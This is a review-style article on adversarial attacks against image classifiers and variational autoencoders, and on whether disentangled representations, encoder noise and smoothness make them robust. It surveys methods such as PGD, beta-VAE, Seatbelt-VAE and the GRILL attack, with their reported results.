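# Disentangled representations for adversarial robustness: variational autoencoders, their costs, and the difficulty of text

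## Adversarial examples, variational autoencoders and disentanglement

Disentangled representation learning means training a model to keep different kinds of information about an input in separate parts of its internal representation. A model that encodes photographs of faces might store the pose in one number and the lighting in another. Researchers first pursued this to make models easier to interpret and to reuse on new tasks. Since about 2019 they have also used it to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed in small ways to make a model get them wrong. Many of these defences use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them from the compressed form. Researchers still don't know whether the separation itself makes a classifier robust. Generative models may also take too many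 resources to train for this purpose, and the approach may fail on text.

### Finding an adversarial example

Take a classifier f, an image x with the correct label y, and a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. An attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss as far as possible within a budget ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The permitted images x + δ form the ε-ball around x. The ball's shape depends on the norm used to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, the ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Any image in the ball that the classifier misclassifies is an adversarial example.

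Attackers can't search such a ball exhaustively, so they follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel changes. The fast gradient sign method, which needs the least computation, moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It starts from a random point in the ball, then repeatedly computes the gradient, moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the ball. The attacker runs this for tens or hundreds of steps and may start again from another random point. For the ℓ∞ norm, projecting means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. Say a pixel has the value 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and the random start puts it at 0.51. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.52,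 then 0.53, then 0.54, which the projection clips to 0.53.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues established PGD's reputation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

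The same paper gave adversarial training its usual form, choosing the network's parameters to minimise the average of the maximised loss. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the network on the perturbed versions, so each update takes several times more computation. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. In 2017 the adversarially trained networks reached more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access to the network. Against weaker attacks prepared on a different network, the CIFAR-10 figure was above 64%. A defence built on disentangling has to be compared with adversarial training, and the gap between 46% and 64% shows how much the result depends on the attacker.

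### What the attacker knows

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system. PGD in its plain form requires this knowledge because computing the gradient takes the network's weights. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. If a defence places a VAE in front of a classifier, a grey-box attacker might know the classifier but not the VAE. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complained that papers had used these terms for slightly different settings. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the paper states which parts of the system the attacker knew.

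An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence being tested. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020, but this did not ensure that the defences were robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, including a generative classifier, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. They used only known tools, two of which are relevant to generative defences. If a defence uses randomness, as a VAE does, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformation). If a step has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the real step in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

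So every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend sanity checks on the attack. For example, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the budget ε is very large, and if it doesn't, the attack is probably broken.

### Robust and non-robust features

None of this explains why such small changes work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers pick up patterns which really do predict the label but which an attacker can easily alter. They define a feature as any function g that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

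E[y · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if some correlation remains even when the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input:

E[min over δ of y · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, because both reduce the loss.

To test this, they took CIFAR-10 training images, picked a new class at random for each, and added a small adversarial perturbation until a standard network assigned the image to that class. Then they relabelled the image to match. To a person, most of the labels look wrong, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". A network trained only on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training. In a harsher variant, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one,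 so that the robust features pointed to the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify real images. In a companion experiment, they built training images that preserved only the features an adversarially trained network relied on, and standard training on these images produced a network with substantial robustness.

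This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that networks use them. It does not establish that every adversarial example comes from them, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, citing another researcher's perturbations that fool a network but carry no learnable signal. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that adversarial examples arise because networks store more features than they have dimensions. The 2019 account was more useful for these defences because it gave them non-robust features to separate from robust ones.

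### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which most early disentanglement methods build on. A VAE has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an input x and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the latent code, the list of numbers that summarises the input. These define a distribution over codes, whereas an ordinary autoencoder produces a single code for each input. The model samples a code z from this distribution, and the decoder turns z into a probability distribution over inputs, which provides the reconstruction.

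Random sampling hinders training because one cannot differentiate a random draw with respect to μ and σ. Kingma and Welling's reparameterisation trick draws noise η separately from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σ · η. For any given η, z changes smoothly with μ and σ, so gradients can flow from the decoder back into the encoder.

Ideally one would train the model to maximise log p(x), the log-probability it assigns to the data, but that requires an integral over all possible codes which nobody can compute for a neural decoder. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that is never larger, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

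ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction quality, which is how probable the original input is under the decoder, averaged over codes sampled from the encoder. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for this input, and p(z) is the prior, a fixed distribution that is nearly always a standard normal in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so this term penalizes the difference between the encoder's distribution and the prior for each input.

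For a code with one dimension the charge has a simple formula:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Suppose the encoder returns μ = 2 and σ = 0.5. Then KL = ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 2.32 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Two of those nats come from the mean's distance from zero, and the rest from σ being less than 1. Multiplying the penalty by β = 4 raises it to about 9.3 nats. Moving the mean from 2 to 1 would save 1.5 nats under the plain ELBO and 6 nats with β = 4, so the encoder keeps the mean at 2 only if doing so improves the reconstruction by more than that saving. The code therefore loses details that contribute little to the reconstruction. At the extreme, every input gets μ = 0 and σ = 1, the penalty is zero and the code carries no information. This failure is called posterior collapse, and it is a particular problem with discrete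 data such as text.

### One dimension per factor

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the factor β and left the rest of the ELBO unchanged. It follows Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2013) in defining a disentangled representation as one in which each latent dimension responds to a single factor of variation in the data and hardly at all to the others. This is the unsupervised meaning of the word, since the training uses no labels. On celebrity photographs, an ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender, while the model with β = 250 gave head angle, emotion and hairstyle their own dimensions. The right value of β varies a good deal, and the same team used β = 5 for images of chairs and β = 20 for synthetic faces.

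Reconstructions suffer as β rises, a trade-off that Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, put down to information lost in the narrower code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, located the loss more exactly. Averaged over the data set, the KL penalty is the sum of three quantities:

- the mutual information between input and code, which is what the decoder has to work with
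- the total correlation, which measures how far the dimensions of the code are from being statistically independent
- the departure of each single dimension from its prior

A large β penalizes all three terms, but only the total correlation concerns independence between dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore put the extra weight on that term alone in their model, β-TCVAE. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE. The two models estimate the total correlation differently. β-TCVAE computes a weighted estimate from each training batch. Kim and Mnih shuffle each dimension of the code separately across the batch, which removes any dependence between dimensions, and train a second network to tell shuffled codes from real ones. The better this network separates them, the higher the total correlation. *A Unified Latent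 Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) presents a single loss function that includes the plain VAE, β-VAE and FactorVAE as special cases.

But independence does not guarantee disentanglement. Kim and Mnih note that a collapsed code, which contains no information about the input, has a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues make a related point about classical methods such as principal component analysis, whose independent axes need not correspond to factors a person would recognise.

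### Why labels came in

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) formalizes this weakness in a theorem. Suppose two independent, standard normal factors generate a set of images, with z₁ controlling size and z₂ controlling brightness. The variables u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes size with brightness. A decoder that takes u and v, undoes the mixing and then draws the picture produces the same images with the same frequencies, so no one can tell from the images alone which pair of variables is the real one. The theorem shows that any prior with two or more independent dimensions allows infinitely many such mixings, in which every new variable depends on every old one. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without assumptions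 about both the model and the data.

Real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They could not find a reliable way to recognise a good run without labels. The settings that scored best on one data set, when used on another, matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 59.3% of the time.

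As the penalty grew, the sampled codes became less correlated, as intended, but the total correlation of the encoder's means generally went up. People who want to build classifiers on these codes usually give this finding too little notice, even though the mean is the usual representation. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that metrics do not always agree on which codes are disentangled.

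Some researchers have pushed back on the theorem, but because it leaves room for assumptions, their papers read more as proposals for which assumption to make than as refutations. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) starts from the observation that VAEs often disentangle factors without being designed to. Earlier work traces this to the common practice of giving the encoder's distribution no correlations between dimensions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) drops the assumption that the factors are statistically independent and assumes instead that they influence the data in orthogonal ways.

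Locatello and colleagues asked future authors to be explicit about supervision. This was easy for anyone building a defence, since a classifier's training data already have labels. Most of the defences therefore use "disentangled" in a supervised sense, in which the code has two blocks. The first block is trained so that a classifier can predict the label from it. The decoder receives both blocks, so the second has to hold whatever else the reconstruction needs, such as background or lighting. The factors within the second block can remain entangled with one another. Some methods also penalise covariance between the blocks to discourage redundancy. *What We Don't C* (2025) notes that this adds weights that must be tuned so that no term dominates the others.

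Even with labels, forcing parts of a code to be independent reduces their alignment with the labelled attributes, as Łazęcka (2026) proves in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*. For example, if most of the cows in a data set stand on grass, a label block that must be independent of the background loses some information about cows.

### The information bottleneck, and the case for hope

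Another route to a code that holds only what matters is older than all of these models. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked for the shortest code Z of a signal X that still predicts a second variable Y. Their example is speech: a transcript is far smaller than the sound wave and loses none of the words. Writing I for mutual information, they minimise

I(Z; X) − β · I(Z; Y)

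A larger β preserves more information here, the opposite of its effect in the β-VAE. A VAE's code must also let the decoder rebuild the whole input, whereas a bottleneck code only needs to predict the label. An attacker cannot exploit information that the code has discarded, but non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them, do predict the label, so a bottleneck has no special reason to discard them.

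An example from Higgins and colleagues illustrates why disentangling might help. They imagine a generator of apples that sets shape, size and colour independently. If the code keeps these apart, a classifier that relies on shape performs just as well when size or colour varies. By the same reasoning, if an adversarial perturbation changes only the part of the code that the classifier does not use, the classifier's answer stays the same, whatever the method of attack. In 2018, Chen and colleagues remarked in passing that disentangled codes had turned out more robust to attack, citing a single source.

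Robustness depends on which part of the latent code the perturbation changes. Neither the ELBO nor the total-correlation penalty limits how far the label block can move when the input moves by ε, and a term that rewards predicting the label will, if anything, draw non-robust features into that block. The encoder can be attacked like any other neural network, and a white-box attacker will choose the perturbation that shifts the label block most.

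## Attacks on variational autoencoders and the effect of disentangling penalties, 2016–2021

The first attacks on VAEs aimed to make the decoder produce the wrong picture rather than to fool a classifier. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) gives an example of how this could do harm. Two people with copies of the same VAE save bandwidth by sending each other only the latent codes of their images. An attacker puts a slightly altered photograph of a kitten on a web page. The sender encodes it and transmits the code, and the receiver's decoder turns the code into a picture containing a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

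### Attacking the code or the output

An attacker who wants an image x to come out as a target image x_t can aim at the latent code or at the finished picture. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, aimed at the code:

minimise KL(q(z|x + δ) ‖ q(z|x_t)) + λ‖δ‖ over δ

The first term is small when the altered image and the target image have nearly the same distribution over codes, in which case the decoder will produce nearly the same picture for both. The second term penalizes the size of the change. The attacker runs the search for many values of λ, from values that barely penalize distortion to values that penalize it heavily, and chooses a compromise instead of setting a fixed limit ε on the change.

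The output attack ignores the code and compares pictures. Writing x̂ for the reconstruction, the attacker solves

minimise ‖x̂(x + δ) − x_t‖ + λ‖δ‖ over δ

Tabacof and colleagues also tried the output attack, but it only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues had more success with a version built on the VAE's own training loss, though the result depended on the data. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, they used a single picture of a zero as the target. The latent attack turned about 85 of 100 images into convincing zeros, and the output attack about 5. On CelebA, which contains celebrity faces, the output attack did slightly better. It was also three to four times slower than the latent attack, because every step of the search has to run the decoder.

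In a third attack, Kos and colleagues trained a classifier on the latent codes of MNIST digits, where it reached 98% accuracy, and then perturbed the images to fool it. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and every wrong answer was the class the attacker had chosen. The classifier was easier to fool than the decoder, since many of the reconstructions did not turn into the chosen digit.

It is hard to make a VAE reconstruct an image of the attacker's choosing. When Tabacof and colleagues applied distortions of the size that fools a classifier, the reconstructions hardly changed. They had hoped to find a point at which the output suddenly flipped to the target, but moving the output closer to the target required a proportional increase in distortion. Classifiers showed the same proportionality in their logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. The conversion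 makes the change of class look abrupt. Part of a VAE's apparent robustness therefore comes from the task, since the attacker has to reproduce an entire target image, whereas fooling a classifier only requires pushing one score past another.

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) measured this trade-off in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*. For each pair of images, they ran the attack at 51 values of λ and plotted the remaining distance to the target against the distortion of the input. They used the area under the curve as a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more resistant. A plain VAE scored 25 against the latent attack and 27 against the output attack. They also tested DRAW, a VAE that builds its image in 16 steps. Without its attention mechanism, DRAW scored 75 against the latent attack, three times the plain VAE's score, but only 26 against the output attack.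 With attention, it scored 95 and 47. Even the best attacks left visible marks on the input whenever they came close to the target.

The DRAW result is a reason for caution about what follows. Most of the defences below were designed to resist the latent attack, and a model can resist that attack while being as vulnerable to another as an undefended VAE.

### Lookup tables and gaps

None of these papers offered a defence. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) started by asking why the attacks work. An attack passes through the encoder and then the decoder. To succeed, it needs a small change in the pixels to move the code a long way, or a small change in the code to alter the picture a lot. If both networks are smooth, so that small changes in input produce small changes in output, the attack has little effect.

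If a VAE's encoder adds almost no noise, training requires only that each image's own code decode to that image. Neighbouring codes need not decode to similar images, so the decoder can act as a lookup table, with unrelated faces at neighbouring codes. There are also gaps between the codes of the training images. The ELBO does not constrain the decoder's output in those gaps, so the output there is arbitrary, and an attacker can alter an input so that its code falls in one.

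Suppose a perturbation shifts one dimension of the code by 0.3. If the encoder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shift is three standard deviations. Only about one in 370 codes sampled during training landed at least that far from the centre, so the decoder was rarely trained to rebuild the image from there. If the standard deviation is 1, the shift is only 0.3 standard deviations. About three in four sampled codes landed at least that far away, and the decoder was trained to rebuild the same image from all of them, so a shift of this size has little effect on its output.

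Willetts and colleagues describe this in terms of how much the code distributions of different images overlap, an idea they take from earlier work by Mathieu and others. More overlap means fewer gaps and a smoother decoder, but it also means that some codes could have come from more than one image, so the reconstructions get worse. Later defences try to soften this trade-off between robustness and reconstruction.

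Penalties designed for disentangling also increase overlap. The total-correlation penalty of the β-TCVAE does this with less damage than the penalty of the β-VAE, which also strips information from the codes. Suppose the codes in two dimensions fill the upper-left and lower-right corners of a square and leave the other two corners empty. You can then infer a lot about one coordinate from the other, and total correlation measures this dependence. Penalizing it pushes the model to fill the empty corners, but can't close a gap that runs along an axis. On CelebA with β = 10, the encoder noise of the β-VAE levelled off, while that of the β-TCVAE spread to higher values.

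### The Seatbelt-VAE

Willetts and colleagues trained β-TCVAEs on dSprites (simple two-dimensional shapes), Chairs (rendered chairs) and 3D Faces (synthetic heads), and attacked them with the latent objective at 50 values of λ. They judged success by how low the attacker could push this objective. For every data set, the attacker's loss was much higher with β above 1 than with β = 1 (an ordinary VAE). Varying the number of latent dimensions from 4 to 128 made little difference. In many cases the loss began to fall again when β became too large.

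The total-correlation penalty made reconstructions worse. To recover some of the lost quality, they turned to hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of codes and usually reconstruct better. In the simplest kind, each code generates the one below it, and only the bottom code feeds the decoder. Adding the penalty here did not produce the robustness they had seen in single-layer models. Their explanation is that the picture depends directly only on the bottom code, so an attacker who controls that code controls the output, whatever the layers above contain.

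They therefore built the Seatbelt-VAE, which connects every layer to the decoder and penalises the total correlation of the top one. An attacker now has to match the target's codes in all the layers at once. They tested the model with an attack that tried to do this, because it worked slightly better than attacking the top or bottom layer alone. With a single layer, the Seatbelt-VAE is a β-TCVAE.

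In one example, the attacker starts from a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman and tries to make the model output an image of the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE produced a face much like Wintour's, the β-TCVAE produced a face like neither person's, and the Seatbelt-VAE still produced Jackman's. The defence also worked against attacks that aimed for a smaller change, such as rotating a heart shape in dSprites without changing anything else.

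At the largest β, the attacker's loss against the Seatbelt-VAE on Chairs and 3D Faces was about 10⁷ times higher than at β = 1. This factor overstates the improvement, because the loss is a KL divergence between distributions over codes, summed over layers, and can become enormous without a matching change in the images. Willetts and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, which only doubled. The models ranked in the same order under all three attacks they tried: the latent attack, an output attack, and a latent attack with a different measure of distance.

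A model that produces blurry images might resist attack only because it can't reproduce any image well, including the target. One test of this compared two distances in the β-TCVAE as β rose: how far the model's reconstruction was from the target when given the target itself, and how far the attacked result remained from the target. Under latent attacks the second distance grew faster, so blur does not account for the whole gain in robustness. Under output attacks the difference was much less clear. The Seatbelt-VAE also lost less quality than the β-TCVAE as β increased. With four layers and β = 20, it kept celebrities' faces recognisable, while the β-TCVAE lost many of their finer features.

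The version published at ICLR in 2021 included a test more relevant to defending classifiers. Willetts and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' latent codes, then attacked the VAE by moving each image's code towards that of an image with a different label. The accuracies below come from their paper, except for the accuracy before the attack, which is calculated from the drop they report.

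| Model | SVHN, before | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The improvement is large, but the accuracies remain low. Both data sets have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy. An ordinary network reaches about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and none of these models gets past 57% even before the attack. On CIFAR-10 the Seatbelt-VAE also starts nine points below the plain VAE, so its drop is small partly because it had less accuracy to lose. Classifiers trained on the reconstructions did no better, reaching at most 41% on SVHN and 38% on CIFAR-10 under attack.

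This was also not the hardest test available, because the attacker tried to imitate the code of another image instead of following the gradient of the classifier's loss. Kos and colleagues had already shown that following that gradient could reduce a code classifier's accuracy on MNIST to 0%. The figures in the table can't be compared with the 46% accuracy that adversarial training achieved on CIFAR-10 in 2017, which was measured under a white-box attack on the classifier with a fixed budget.

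### Did disentanglement do it?

Willetts and colleagues write that they are not suggesting that disentangled representations should be any more robust, and that the improvements in robustness were generally not due to any noticeable gain in disentanglement. For β-TCVAEs trained on faces and chairs, they found no simple relationship between the attacker's loss and the mutual information gap, a score that is high when each factor of variation is captured mainly by one dimension of the code. They used β only to control the strength of regularisation.

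Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, supplied a theory of what the dial does. They first needed a definition. A classifier is robust to a perturbation if the label stays the same, but any change to a VAE's input changes its output a little, and the output varies from one sample to the next anyway. So they call a model f r-robust to a perturbation δ if the output is more likely than not to stay within a distance r:

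P(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ r) > ½

For a VAE they measure the distance from the picture that the decoder draws from the mean code. The margin R of an input is then the size below which every perturbation leaves the model r-robust. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on it:

R ≥ σ_min · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖

Here σ_min is the smallest standard deviation among the encoder's code dimensions, and p is the probability that the reconstruction stays within r when only the encoder's own noise disturbs it. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.5 becomes 0. J is the encoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each code mean changes with each pixel, and ‖J‖ is its overall size.

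The proof assumes the worst possible decoder, which draws acceptable pictures on one side of a flat boundary in code space and unacceptable ones on the other. It then calculates how far the code must move before half the samples cross the boundary. This distance increases with the width of the noise. Dividing it by the Jacobian converts it into a distance in pixels, which is longer when the encoder is smooth.

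For example, if ‖J‖ = 2, σ_min = 0.1 and p = 0.98, the guaranteed margin is about 0.10. If the noise rises to 0.5 and p falls to 0.84 because the samples scatter more, the margin still grows to about 0.25. If the noise rises to 1 and p falls to 0.5, the guarantee disappears. Noise helps until the reconstructions become unreliable even without an attack, which is why too large a β undoes the benefit. Halving ‖J‖ doubles the margin at any of these settings.

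The bound assumes that the encoder is linear around the input and that the attack moves the mean of the code but not its spread. Camuto and colleagues checked the second assumption on three image sets and found that shifting the mean caused most of the damage. The guarantee also depends on sampling, so it does not apply to a system that decodes the mean code without adding noise, as Kos and colleagues did in their experiments.

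The most informative experiment on disentanglement comes from Camuto and colleagues, who took ordinary VAEs on MNIST and added a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation. Robustness rose with the constant, both against random noise and against what they call a maximum-damage attack, in which the attacker has no target and tries to push the reconstruction as far as possible from the original reconstruction. They did not add a penalty for independence or raise β, so the extra noise was enough by itself to increase robustness.

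They then showed that β acts on both quantities in the bound. For a β-VAE, the best possible distribution over codes is

q(z|x) ∝ p(z) · p(x|z)^(1/β)

so a larger β weakens the evidence from the image relative to the prior. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and the image by itself would pin a code dimension down to within 0.1. With the decoder held fixed, the encoder's standard deviation is about 0.10 at β = 1, 0.30 at β = 10 and 0.71 at β = 100. An approximation to the β-VAE objective also contains a penalty on the encoder's Jacobian that grows with β. On MNIST, as predicted, the noise rose, the Jacobian shrank and the margins widened. Penalising the Jacobian directly was less successful, because it harmed the model as a generator.

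The evidence favours noise and smoothness over disentanglement as sources of robustness. Adding noise improves robustness without a disentangling term, and among penalised models the disentanglement score does not predict robustness. Independence still contributes, since the total-correlation penalty closes gaps by making the dimensions less dependent, but this is different from giving each dimension one meaningful factor. The noise experiment used only MNIST, and the comparison with disentanglement scores covered only two data sets and one kind of model. All of the evidence concerns unsupervised penalties and reconstructions, so codes split into two blocks using labels could behave differently.

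### Building smoothness in

If robustness depends on smoothness, a model can be trained to be smooth. *Double Backpropagation for Training Autoencoders against Adversarial Attack* (2020) attributes adversarial examples to training that ignores the autoencoder's gradients, and includes those gradients in training. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) limits the networks' Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In its examples, an attacker tries to make the model reconstruct a handwritten 7 as a 2. At the same perturbation size, the attack is less successful on a model with a Lipschitz constant of 5 than on a standard VAE, although larger perturbations do more damage to both. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021), which uses harmonic analysis, links the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, a larger fixed encoder variance lowered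 the Lipschitz constants of both encoder and decoder, and the attacks did less damage.

*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) trains the model against a computed limit on how badly it can perform anywhere in a region around each input. This limit holds for every attack within the region, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas the measurements on the Seatbelt-VAE provide no such guarantee.

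Adversarial training is another way to smooth an encoder. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, applied it to the VAE inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They attacked each image's reconstruction with ten steps of PGD (ε = 8/255) and trained the encoder so that the unchanged decoder could still recover the original from the attacked image. Another loss term kept the codes of clean images close to their old values. Training took 5,000 steps.

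Their results suggest that robustness need not reduce reconstruction quality as much as it did in the β-TCVAE. On clean photographs from the COCO data set, three of four quality measures improved slightly and the fourth, perceptual similarity, got slightly worse. Without the term that held the clean codes in place, perceptual similarity worsened much more. The new encoder also performed far better on images altered by PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, tools that add perturbations to protect pictures from AI editing. Because these tools already existed, the results are weaker evidence of robustness to perturbations designed for this encoder. The method used no disentangling penalty at any stage.

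### Who gets the protection

An average over a data set can hide large differences between the people in it. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, trained β-VAEs on CelebA with β = 1, 5 and 10. They attacked 60 images from each of four groups (young men, young women, old men and old women), aiming to move each image's code as far as possible from its original position.

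Under attack, every group's reconstructions changed least at β = 5. At β = 10 they were about as vulnerable as at β = 1, which fits the theory that robustness rises and then falls as β increases. Reconstructions of old women, the smallest group in the data, were the least robust, and setting β to 5 did not remove the gap. Group size does not fully explain the differences, because reconstructions of men were more robust than those of women even though the data contained fewer men.

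Even at β = 5, attacked pictures of older people tended to come out looking like members of the majority, and their perturbed codes had landed among those of young women or young men. A larger β made a gender classifier more accurate on the attacked reconstructions, but unevenly across groups. From β = 1 to β = 5, accuracy rose from 73% to 93% for young women and from 58% to 78% for old women. For both groups of men, accuracy was higher at β = 10 than at β = 5. The best β therefore depends on whether one measures the change in the picture or the classifier's label.

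Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues conclude that more disentanglement can improve fairness. Their experiment can't establish this, because changing β also changes the encoder's noise and smoothness, which Camuto and colleagues had shown to matter independently of disentanglement.

### Stronger attacks and a defence at test time

Other defences try to repair the code after the attack. One uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that explores a probability distribution in small steps guided by its gradient. For each input, the method moves the code towards regions that are likely under the model, and the decoder then reconstructs the input from the corrected code. This defence doesn't require retraining the VAE, but it adds computation for every input.

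In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this defence with attacks designed to get around it. They argue that the usual attacks on autoencoders are too weak because some layers shrink gradients almost to nothing in certain directions. If three layers in a row each shrink the gradient by a factor of 100, only a millionth of it reaches the pixels, and the attacker's search stalls. The model then looks robust even though a harmful perturbation exists.

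Their attack, GRILL, multiplies the change in the output by the sum of the changes at all the intermediate layers:

maximise D_out · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁) over δ

By the product rule, the gradient of this expression includes the gradients of the early layers, scaled by the damage to the output, D_out. These gradients pass through fewer layers, so they do not vanish. Adding up the changes at each layer without multiplying by D_out gave a weaker attack.

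On undefended models trained on CelebA, GRILL damaged the output of a β-VAE about as much as the best older attack did, and damaged the output of a VAE with a total-correlation penalty up to 13% more. When the models used the Monte Carlo defence and the attacker accounted for it, GRILL's advantage grew to as much as 78% for the β-VAE and 35% for the total-correlation model. The defence still reduced the damage overall, but an evaluation that used only the older attacks would have made it look considerably more effective than it was.

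NVAE, the hierarchical model in the study, fared worst. It has many layers of codes, and it contained many layers that shrink gradients. GRILL did 38% to 57% more damage to an undefended NVAE than latent attacks aimed at all its layers together. Willetts and colleagues had used the same kind of latent attack on the Seatbelt-VAE, which is also hierarchical. Some of the Seatbelt-VAE's measured robustness may therefore come from gradients that faded before they reached the input, but Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test that model.

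## Variational autoencoders as defences for image classifiers, 2016–2020

The attacks described so far damaged a picture, but a wrong label usually matters more. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used VAEs in three ways to prevent wrong labels. A classifier can work from a compressed, noisy code instead of the image. A VAE can redraw the image, ideally without the perturbation, before an ordinary classifier receives it. A system can also use a separate generative model for each class and choose the class whose model fits the image best. All three gave good early results, but most of those results were not repeated under stronger attacks.

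### Classifying from a compressed code

The information bottleneck depends on the mutual information between the code and the image, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got around this with the machinery of the VAE. A sample z from the encoder goes to a small classifier q(y|z), and training minimises

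E[−log q(y|z)] + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))

where p(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and r(z) is a fixed standard normal. The first term is the usual classification loss, and lowering it raises a lower bound on what the code tells you about the label. The second term is an upper bound on what the code tells you about the image. This is the β-VAE objective with a label to predict in place of an image to rebuild, so a larger β means more compression. Alemi and colleagues expected robustness because each image now occupies a region of code space instead of a single point, and a small, idiosyncratic change in the pixels should get lost in the noise.

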